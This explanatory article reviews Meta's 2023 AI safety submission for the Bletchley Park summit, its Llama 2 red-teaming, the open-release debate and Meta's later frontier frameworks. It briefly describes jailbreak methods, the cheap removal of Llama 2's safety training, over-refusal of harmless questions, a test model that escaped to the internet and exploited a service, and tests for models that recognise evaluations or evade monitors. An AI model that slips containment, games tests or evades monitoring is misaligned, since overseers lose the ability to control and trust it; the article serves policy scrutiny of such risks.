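# Meta's overview of its AI safety policies for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

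## What the UK government asked AI companies to publish

In October 2023 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published an overview of its safety policies for artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government had asked several leading AI developers to describe such policies under nine headings before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI also responded. No law required the companies to respond, and each chose how much to disclose.

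### The Bletchley Park summit and the request

The AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and backed a scientific report on the subject led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some governments and companies also agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release.

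Britain opened formal talks with other countries and AI developers on 4 September. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the preparations to Parliament on 19 September in a statement titled *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). It lists five objectives for the summit, including to discuss what individual organisations should do to make the most advanced AI safer. Her request that month for written safety policies served that objective.

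The answers appeared on 27 October, five days before the summit opened. The UK government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A government web page of the same date, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), lists seven, adding Inflection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, explained in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that Inflection was "a late addition to the list". *Policy Updates* (2023), on the summit's website, links to each of the seven companies' answers heading by heading.

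### Frontier AI, open release and Llama 2

*Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which the UK government issued alongside the companies' answers, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard rises as the technology advances, so a model that meets it one year may fall well short the next. The government wrote the paper for a very small number of developers and did not expect companies working at a lower level of risk to consider the same range of measures.

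Much of the argument over Meta's answer is about how a company gives other people access to a model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send queries through an application programming interface (API). In its answer to the UK request, OpenAI (2023) said that it offered outsiders its most capable models through an API and shared the weights only with its partner Microsoft.

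In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights for download. Many people, including Meta, call this "open source", although the licence may still forbid some uses. A developer that instead offers the model through an API can monitor how people use it, block a customer or withdraw the model. For this reason, *Deployment corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling dangerous models after release, covers systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It excludes openly released models such as Meta's Llama 2, for which such restrictions are "largely unenforceable".

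Llama 2 was a large language model, which learns from a large amount of text and writes text in response to a user's instructions. Meta released it earlier in 2023 and used it as the main example in its answer to the government (Meta, 2023). Anyone could ask to download it under Meta's own licence, which came with a list of prohibited uses. Meta also ran AI features in its own apps, including an assistant called Meta AI, so it had experience both with offering a model for download and with providing AI through its own products.

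Red teaming, another term that recurs in the companies' answers, means testing a model by attacking it as an adversary would. A red team might disguise a request for help with a crime as fiction to see whether the model complies. Developers use red teaming alongside model evaluations such as benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that give repeatable measurements.

### The nine areas and the 42 practices

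The UK government's companion paper divides the nine areas into 42 practices, each with more detailed suggestions beneath it.

| Area | Practices | What it asks of a developer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Decide in advance which levels of risk would trigger added safeguards or a pause. | UK government |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Test models for dangerous abilities and other harms throughout their life, and let independent outsiders test them too. | White House commitments |
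| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Give governments, other developers, users and the public suitable information about models and their risks. | White House commitments |
| Security controls including securing model weights | 8 | Protect models and the systems around them against theft, tampering and disloyal staff. | White House commitments |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws in a model. | White House commitments |
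| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Help people recognise AI-made content, for example through watermarks. | White House commitments |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Study the risks, build defences against them and share the findings. | White House commitments |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Watch for harmful uses, block them and prepare to withdraw a model quickly. | UK government |
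| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Check training data and remove material that could make a model more dangerous. | UK government |

The White House commitments were voluntary pledges that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British list had the same seven companies once Inflection joined it. In *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), Microsoft presented the UK government's request as a continuation of the White House commitments.

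Seven of the eight pledges correspond to six of the nine British areas. The area on reporting covers two pledges, one to share information among companies and governments and one to publish what a model can and cannot do. The pledge to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change has no counterpart. In the six matching areas, the government was asking companies how they were carrying out promises they had already made. In the other three, capability scaling, misuse and training data, it was asking for more than they had pledged.

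The American pledges also had a narrow scope. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A company that signed in July could therefore have no obligations under those commitments for the models it had already released.

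The examples do not include Llama 2. The list is only illustrative, so the omission is weak evidence about Meta's technical standing, but it suggests that Llama 2 was not the first model the drafters thought of as one of the most powerful. The UK government still counted Meta among the frontier companies when it sent out its request.

The 42 practices differ greatly in how much they require of companies. Almost any AI laboratory could claim to "conduct research to advance AI safety", but other practices would change how a company works. For example, officials suggested that independent testers should have enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model, and access to a version without its safety measures, which would show what a user could obtain by breaking through the safeguards. They also proposed that a developer tell the government about a model before training it and give reasons to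 believe that the training run carries no unacceptable risk. The practices on misuse include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and identity checks on API customers. Officials wrote that section for models offered through an API, and acknowledged that many of its methods are unavailable to a company that releases weights openly.

Soares, writing for MIRI, called most of the nine requests "fine asks" but said they lacked independent risk assessment. The companion paper does call for outside evaluators and external verification, but Soares went further and wanted a standing panel of actuaries to estimate the danger each company posed, separately from the value of its products. He also argued that a company's conduct matters more than its written answers to a government. Soares favours an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans, so no developer could meet his standard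 for an adequate policy while continuing that work. His point about written answers does not depend on that view, because the government asked companies to describe their own practices and set up no check on the descriptions.

### What responsible capability scaling demands

Responsible capability scaling is the most demanding for companies of the three areas the government added, because it ties decisions about future models to rules set beforehand. The UK government's companion paper describes a process in which a developer assesses a model's risks before training it as well as before releasing it, since a dangerous model can do harm even before its release if someone steals or leaks it. The developer also sets risk thresholds, which are levels of assessed risk at which it must act. For each threshold, it names the safeguards it will put in place and commits not to proceed without them.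 After adding the safeguards, it assesses the risk again in case they are too weak.

Officials asked developers to define risk thresholds using observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. For example, a developer that decides not to release a model that makes serious cyberattacks much easier would need to say which test results would count as crossing that threshold. Officials also suggested a lower, precautionary threshold, so that the developer starts to act before a model reaches the level that causes most concern. If a model crosses a threshold and the promised safeguards are not ready, the developer should be prepared to pause training or to reduce access to a model already in use. Officials suggested warning customers in advance that this could happen.

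The officials conceded that the science of evaluating models was too young to supply tests that would reliably detect every risk, so they advised developers to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well. This leaves some discretion to a company with a commercial interest in going ahead, and several of the seven practices seem designed to limit it. A developer would tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. The board might approve the whole policy, named individuals would answer for key decisions, and outsiders would verify that the company was following its own rules. Officials also advised releasing models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, and they classed open release as irreversible.

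According to the shorter account in the UK government's press release, such a policy should specify which risks the company will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it will slow or pause its work. Some developers later wrote policies of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared published examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's safeguards are insufficient.

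### Legal standing and timing

The government requested the policies and attached no penalty to a refusal. In a later statement to the UK Parliament, it again described its role as working with companies and encouraging them to publish. The companion paper has no more legal force than the request, and in it the government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It called its list of practices a potential menu, left developers to judge which ones suited their models, and warned that some might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

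The paper was also meant to help readers of the companies' answers understand "what good policy might look like", which brings it closer to a standard. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues went further in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, treating all 42 practices as the government's "best practice". In its press release, however, the government stated that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI safety. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation.

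The companion paper came out on the same day as the companies' answers, but the companies had seen some version of it before then. According to the acknowledgements on its last page, officials shared the document with them. The acknowledgements give no date, so the companies may have had it for weeks or only days, and it is unclear whether they had seen it while writing their answers. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, dates Meta's answer to 20 October and OpenAI's to 26 October.

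The headings in those two answers both use "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse" where the published paper has "preventing and monitoring model misuse", and they share other wording that differs from the paper's. Both companies most likely took their headings from the September request or from an early draft. Neither arranged its answer around the 42 practices. If an answer omits a practice, the company may not have followed it, or may not have known to report it.

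## What Meta disclosed in the nine areas

Meta responded under all nine headings, but the level of detail varied widely. It wrote at length about testing, documentation and training data, mostly using Llama 2 as its example. It offered general assurances on capability scaling, and its entire answer on misuse was "See response above".

Four of the answers contain nearly the same passage, in which Meta calls the White House commitments "an important first step" and says they reflect what it had been building into its products for years. Meta then quotes the matching pledge in the answers on reporting, vulnerabilities and security, but quotes none in the answer on capability scaling, which the pledges do not cover.

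### How Meta tested Llama 2

Meta sorted the risks of Llama 2 into three categories: criminal activity, such as terrorism and human trafficking; hateful or harmful behaviour, such as defamation and self-harm; and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. It then looked at how a user might get such material from the model, including by misspelling words, building a request on a false premise, using metaphors, asking the model to play a role or writing in a language other than English.

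The red team included employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Meta also submitted its model to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, where more than 2,500 people attacked systems from several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta called this the largest public AI red-teaming event up to then, but did not report what the hackers found.

Meta referred readers for figures to the paper it had published with the model, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin, Stone et al., 2023). More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. The researchers counted how many prompts each person could write per hour that made the model break Meta's rules. For the smallest version of Llama 2, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. On average, each new version resisted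 90% of the prompts that had worked on earlier ones.

Touvron and colleagues also tested how much safety training the model needed. They kept about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour fixed and gradually added up to 100,000 examples about safety. With more safety examples, the model handled hostile prompts better and remained about as helpful on ordinary requests. It also became more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions that contained alarming words. These results are the most informative part of Meta's evidence because they include a method, a measurement and a drawback. They apply only to the model as Meta released it, before anyone else fine-tuned it.

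Meta disclosed much less about weapons. It tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and wrote that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Neither the overview nor the Llama 2 paper, which uses the same words, gives test scores or describes the safeguards. "Marginal" could mean that the model added little to what a web search would find, or that it gave serious help on rare occasions. Meta had a good reason to withhold the test questions, since they could guide an attacker, but it could still have published overall scores or asked outside experts to confirm the result.

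### Documentation, reports of flaws and misuse

Under model reporting, Meta listed the documents it had released with Llama 2. These included the research paper, a guide for developers, a list of prohibited uses and a model card, a short technical summary of how a model works, what it is for and how it performed in tests. For its consumer features, Meta had added two "system cards", written for ordinary users, to the 22 it already had. All of this information was public and easy to check, but it was for people who already had access to the models. British officials had suggested telling a government about a model before training or releasing it, which Meta did not mention.

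Meta set up four ways to report problems with Llama 2:

- a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for faults in the model;
- a web form for risky output;
- its existing programme for reporting security bugs;
- an email address for breaches of the licence or the list of prohibited uses.

People using AI features in Meta's apps could also report responses they thought harmful, and staff would review the reports and use the findings in further training. Meta did not say how many reports it received, how quickly it dealt with them or what it changed as a result.

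Meta's answer on misuse is "See response above", which refers to an answer that describes these reporting channels and defends open release. The channels are partly relevant, since one of them takes reports of prohibited uses, but they depend on other people noticing misuse and telling Meta. This area was meant to cover how a company itself looks for patterns of misuse, which Meta could at least do for the assistant in its own apps.

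Meta had described such safeguards a month earlier. According to its *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), Meta's teams had built algorithms that "scan and filter out harmful responses" before users see them. *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a longer Meta report that the company cited elsewhere in its answers to the UK government, has a section on classifiers, programs that detect unsafe inputs. The three-word answer therefore understates what Meta was doing in its own products.

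### Security, watermarks and research

On security, Meta wrote that it trained and tested models in physically secure computing environments, with protection suited to each project's sensitivity, and that it had programmes to detect disloyal staff. It promised to protect unreleased frontier model weights like its most valuable trade secrets and to restrict access to employees whose jobs required it. The promise covers only frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", which means models more powerful than the best of mid-2023. Meta named no security standard or outside auditor, so its answer gives little basis for comparing its protection with another company's.

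Restricting access to weights does not by itself keep a model under control during testing. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration in a test by the security firm Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported the incident alongside a similar one at OpenAI. Although no one stole any weights, Meta's incident exposed a weakness in the barrier between a model under test and the outside world, which Meta's 2023 answer did not discuss.

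Meta gave specific examples of how it identified AI-generated material. The image generator in its Meta AI assistant put a visible watermark on each picture, and the company told users when they were talking to an AI. Meta was also developing ways to store information about an image's origin inside the file and working with other companies on a common standard. These measures applied to images and chats in its own products. Meta described no way to identify text that other people generated with Llama 2.

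Meta's answer on research is mostly a list of programmes. In Open Loop, companies and policymakers try out draft rules for AI, and Meta was about to use it to test a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another programme brought university researchers together to study the privacy, safety and security of large language models. Meta had also taken part in a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers used Llama 2 to test a draft standard for managing AI risk. Meta called its investment in research "substantial" but did not give the amount, the number of staff or any findings.

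### Training data

Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from publicly available sources. It then fine-tuned the model with public datasets and more than one million new examples from human annotators. In most of these examples, a person compared two responses and chose the better one. Neither stage used data from Meta's users.

Meta trained the models behind its new consumer features on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos, but not on private posts or on messages between friends and family. It also used people's conversations with its AI features to improve its products, and gave users a command to delete what they had shared.

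Nearly all of the answer is about privacy. Meta put each Llama 2 dataset through a privacy review and excluded some websites that hold a lot of personal information, such as directories. It did not say whether it had also removed dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, as British officials had suggested. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues say that Meta did no further filtering, partly because a model that has seen hateful text is better at recognising it. That reasoning is defensible for hate speech, but it does not settle whether to keep technical material about weapons.

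Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes a different approach. It lists "filtering the data the model learns from" among the company's protections but doesn't specify what Meta removes.

### Capability scaling and the Responsible AI team

In the section on responsible capability scaling, Meta described its experience, its values and its support for the White House commitments, and wrote that it looked forward to discussing the next generation of models at the summit. It set no risk threshold and named no test result or model ability that would make it add safeguards, delay a release or pause training. A reader therefore could not predict from the answer how Meta would respond if a future model turned out to be dangerous.

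One of the few concrete statements in the answer soon went out of date. Meta wrote that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. In November 2023, about three weeks after the UK government published the answers, the news site The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesperson said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the staff would continue to support this work across Meta.

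Meta broke up the team in a reorganisation less than a month after offering it as evidence of the company's commitment to safety. Moving specialists into product groups can give them more influence over what a company builds, but it can also make them answerable to managers with launch dates to meet. The reorganisation does not show that Meta spent less on safety or that the statement was false when the company wrote it.

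### The thresholds Meta added later

Meta first published risk thresholds in February 2025, about 15 months after the summit, in its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025). It wrote the framework in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, another set of voluntary pledges, which it had signed in May 2024. Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

Both frameworks start from catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta identifies one or more "threat scenarios", or ways AI could help cause it. In one scenario from 2025, an AI system breaks into a company's fully patched network and steals the company's secrets without human help. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need, tests for them and assigns the model to one of three levels.

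| Level | Criterion in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Criterion in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned use. | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. | Develop further only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
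| High | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario but does not enable one. | Do not release. Reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | The model gives no significant help. | Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario. | Deploy. |

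The 2025 framework added the condition for stopping that was missing in 2023, but the condition was hard to meet. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that model. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's might never count as critical. After a critical finding, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and classify the model again, possibly at a lower level. Meta acknowledged that it had no reliable numerical measure of how much a model helps an attacker, so senior managers would make the final judgement.

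In 2026 Meta made it easier for a model to reach the upper levels. A model now needs only to be a material factor in a scenario, and the network in the hacking scenario now has typical security rather than the best available. The prescribed responses also became more permissive, at least in their wording. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference at the high level may be small, since the 2025 framework also allowed release once staff had reduced the risk to moderate. At the critical level, Meta replaced an explicit order to stop with a condition for continuing, and Meta itself decides what "acceptable levels" means.

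The 2026 framework also includes numerical thresholds, which bring it closer to what British officials had asked for. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. For biological weapons, Meta's illustrative standard requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known techniques to get round its safeguards. Outsiders can use these figures to argue about whether the standard is high enough, since a model could meet the 40% threshold and still give unsafe responses up to 60% of the time in that test.

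The 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 Meta added loss of control, which it defines as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system, and having no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta tests for two early signs of this. One is that a model becomes impossible to evaluate before deployment, for instance because it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The other is that it disables or evades the systems that monitor it in use. Some initial tests check whether a model can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can carry out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given.

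Meta also listed nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI control of physical machines such as drones, as emerging risks without thresholds. It was still consulting experts on "whether and how to conduct evaluations" of nuclear and radiological risk. This is another reason to give little weight to the marginal findings it had reported in 2023 from tests that included nuclear weapons.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign the risk level. Meta also promised a report on each frontier release, with the test results and the reasons for its decision. In its April 2026 report on Muse Spark, Meta concluded that the model lacked the autonomy needed to pose a loss-of-control risk. These reports give outsiders far more to examine than the 2023 submission did, but Meta still runs the process and makes the final decision.

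### Government testing before release

In its submission, Meta did not mention testing by a government body, which would offer a check on the company's own judgement. It joined an agreement on such tests at the summit a few days later. The UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government set up after the summit and later renamed the AI Security Institute, named Meta among the companies that had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024, Computer Weekly reported, a parliamentary committee was worried that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models, and the committee asked the government to confirm which ones it had tested.

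In January 2025, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* reported that the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. The three that TIME identified came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early access at a meeting with the prime minister in May 2023, which may help explain why their models came first. The list does not rule out a pre-release test of a Meta model, since TIME wrote "at least three" and the institute often keeps its work confidential.

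In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received Meta's most recent frontier models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited commercial and security sensitivities and declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the government could test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July he told Parliament that the institute was receiving early access to recent models from developers including Google DeepMind, eWeek reported. The statements up to January 2026 don't establish whether Meta gave the institute a model before release or refused to.

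The institute did test a Meta model with its American and Singaporean counterparts. They wanted to find out why different teams get different scores on the same test. NIST, which housed the American institute, published their comparison of results on Llama 3.1, a successor to Llama 2. Meta had released the weights, so the institutes could run the model without special access, but tests after an open release come too late to stop the model from spreading.

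Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that in June 2026, more than two and a half years after the summit, the US government was pressing Meta to join a voluntary review programme to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, links the request to growing concern about security and safety.

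### What outsiders could verify

Some of Meta's answers were easy to check in 2023. Anyone could read Llama 2's licence, send in a report or look for the watermark on an image. Researchers could download the model and repeat some of the safety tests. Only Meta could confirm what happened in the weapons tests, how well it guarded unreleased weights and what its training data contained. A measure missing from the answers may still have existed. The misuse answer left out Meta's harmful-response filters, which already existed. The answers also gave no risk thresholds, and these did not appear in a published policy until 2025.

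Outsiders can also compare a written statement with a company's later conduct, as the fate of the Responsible AI team shows, but a statement cannot replace inspection. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the country's AI rules. It also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe.

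## Meta's case for open release and its record since

Meta made its case for open release in one paragraph at the end of its answer on reporting vulnerabilities. Its answer on misuse refers back to that section, so Meta also relied on this paragraph to explain how it dealt with people who used its models to do harm.

### Meta's argument

Meta argued that a company's staff and contractors can test only a small share of the ways people will use a model. Thousands of outsiders running the model and building on it would find faults that the company missed, and some would work out fixes. Meta added that openness lets academics, non-profits and others help check that models behave "in the ways that we as a society expect". As evidence, it cited its experience of releasing more than a thousand models and software frameworks over the previous decade.

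Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, which an API usually doesn't allow. They also don't need anyone's permission. The UK government asked companies not to refuse researchers access because of past or expected criticism, and a company that has published its weights has little power to refuse them.

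Meta's evidence is weaker than its argument. It wrote that it had released the thousand models and frameworks under non-commercial licences, but Llama 2 had a commercial licence and far more uses. Many of the earlier releases were also ordinary software. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can read the code and propose a correction, and most users will want the update. Nobody can correct a language model's weights by reading them line by line, so the developer usually has to train the model further, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it. Meta gave no example of an outsider finding and fixing a safety flaw in Llama 2.

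Outside testers do not always need a model's weights. The hackers at DEF CON also tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which kept the weights of their leading models private. Because those companies controlled every copy in use, they could change them all in response to what the hackers found.

Meta wrote that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences" and that it released models this way "at times". It did not say what would make a model inappropriate, so readers cannot predict from the submission which models Meta would hold back.

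### What Meta relied on in place of monitoring

Because Meta could not monitor how people used downloaded copies of Llama 2, it relied on its licence, a guide for developers and an email address for reports of misuse. The licence incorporated the list of prohibited uses, so violating the list also broke the licence. Meta wrote that it wanted users to act responsibly but did not want to place "undue restrictions" on them.

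The guide explained how to make a product built on Llama 2 safer. It covered the choice of data, fine-tuning, the instructions a product gives the model, checks on the model's output, and the way users interact with the product.

These controls work best on people who want to comply or have something to lose, such as a software company with customers and lawyers. A fraudster running the model on a private computer has little reason to respect the licence or use the guide, and Meta would probably never hear of the misuse. The UK government accepted that a developer can limit misuse "to some extent" by trying to enforce its licence, but saw this as much weaker than control through an API.

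### The UK government's reasoning

The companion paper's case against releasing some models openly has three steps. The first is that a developer cannot recall released weights. If it discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can take down the download page, but copies will remain on other people's computers. Meta had experienced this with the first LLaMA model. It offered the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within weeks someone had posted them publicly online.

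Second, users can change what they download. They may remove the safeguards, add new and possibly dangerous abilities, or combine the model with another one for a purpose the developer never considered. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in October 2023 that they had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. A user with the same skills could therefore remove the training that produced Meta's safety results for Llama 2.

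The third step compares open release with API access, which lets the developer monitor and restrict use, tighten the safeguards or return to an earlier version. The UK government therefore placed open release last in a sequence, after internal use, a public API, and giving the model tools or internet access. Each earlier stage gives the developer a chance to notice harm before a release it cannot reverse.

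Officials also wrote that open models help researchers, including those working on AI safety, and that this benefit may sometimes outweigh the risks. They expected open models to allow more independent evaluation, and thought that public scrutiny of low-risk models could improve understanding of AI safety in general. They were more cautious about openly releasing defensive tools, such as programs that detect AI-made content, because attackers can study a freely available tool and learn to evade it.

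Meta and the British officials therefore agreed that a developer should open some models and keep others closed, but they differed over how to decide which. The officials wanted a developer to assess the risk first and to give weight to the fact that open release is permanent. Meta described the benefits of open release at length but hardly discussed the reasons to keep a model closed.

### Which misuse practices remain after open release

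The companion paper's misuse section concerns models offered through an API, so it would be unfair to mark Meta down for every practice it could not apply to Llama 2. But some of the six practices still apply to a downloaded model.

| Practice | What a developer can do once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Identify and monitor misuse | Part of it. The developer can follow news, research and complaints, but has no record of how people use their own copies. |
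| Filter inputs and outputs | Publish filters with the model. Whoever runs the model can leave them out. |
| Train or instruct the model to avoid harmful outputs | Only before release. Later training improves new versions and leaves existing copies as they were. |
| Restrict or ban API users | Nothing for downloaded copies. The developer can check who is asking only at the moment of download. |
| Roll back or withdraw the model | Nothing for downloaded copies. The developer can stop distributing the model itself. |
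| Keep assessing the safeguards | All of it. The developer and outsiders can go on testing, though any fix will reach only those who install it. |

Two of the six practices, restricting users and withdrawing the model, require control that a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. Continued assessment is still fully possible, as is some monitoring. Meta could have described both in its answer on misuse, for example by explaining how it searched for harmful adaptations of Llama 2.

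The table describes copies that people run themselves. Many customers instead use an open model through a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban users much as the original developer would. This restores some control over ordinary customers, but someone banned by a host can still download the weights and run the model on a powerful enough computer.

### The debate around the summit

Llama 2 had critics before the summit. In September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco offices to object to what they called the "irreversible proliferation" of AI models. Their concern that a release can't be undone is also the first step in the companion paper's argument. The experiment by Gade and colleagues gave critics evidence for the second step, since it suggested that users could remove Meta's safeguards.

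On the eve of the summit, supporters of openness published a joint statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng both signed it. The signatories acknowledged that people could misuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that openness lets independent researchers hold companies to account and helps new competitors enter the market.

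LeCun had gone further on social media a few days earlier, warning that campaigns to restrict open AI would leave a small number of companies in control of the technology. This argument hardly appears in Meta's submission. It could hold even if open models caused more misuse, provided that concentrated control was the greater danger, and it does not depend on outsiders finding faults. Critics could answer that Meta was itself one of the largest technology companies and that competition does not make it possible to recall a released model. Neither side had a measure for comparing the two dangers.

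### The Llama models and Zuckerberg's statements

For about a year and a half after the summit, Meta kept releasing its leading language models openly. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was Meta's most capable model at the time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an accompanying letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives because more people could examine it. He also wrote that well-resourced institutions running open models at scale could keep less powerful bad actors in check.

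In the letter, Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's commercial interests. He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. He also noted that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not make its money by selling access to AI models. That reason would be weaker if Meta began to sell such access.

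In an April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg said Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities changed in a way that made doing so irresponsible. Meta released two Llama 4 models openly in April 2025. That July, he wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source.

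By then Meta was also changing its AI organisation. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that the Llama models "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley" and that Meta hired a new team of researchers. That team's first model was closed.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a proprietary model. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would also include new open-source models. *Life After Llama* called the release a pivot from the open-weights strategy. It also said Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal tests, which combine text with images or other media, but fell short in coding and in tasks where a model acts on a user's behalf.

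Meta returned to open release on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta gave it a "permissive" licence. This was Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of prohibited uses, so it lacked one of the main controls that Meta had cited for Llama 2.

On the same day, Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of a much stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that control of it must be extremely concentrated. Chan reports that he also claimed other laboratories mostly build AI for companies and governments, which would shift power from individuals to institutions. LeCun made a similar argument in 2023. Meta's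 submission had defended openness mainly as a way to find faults, whereas in 2026 Zuckerberg defended it mainly as a way to distribute power.

The essay also made a national argument. In *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 describes Zuckerberg's complaint that American laboratories face tighter limits on training data than foreign ones. Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted the United States to make its own open models the best in the world. 鲍 also calls Muse Spark 1.2 Meta's most powerful model, which made the promise to release its weights significant.

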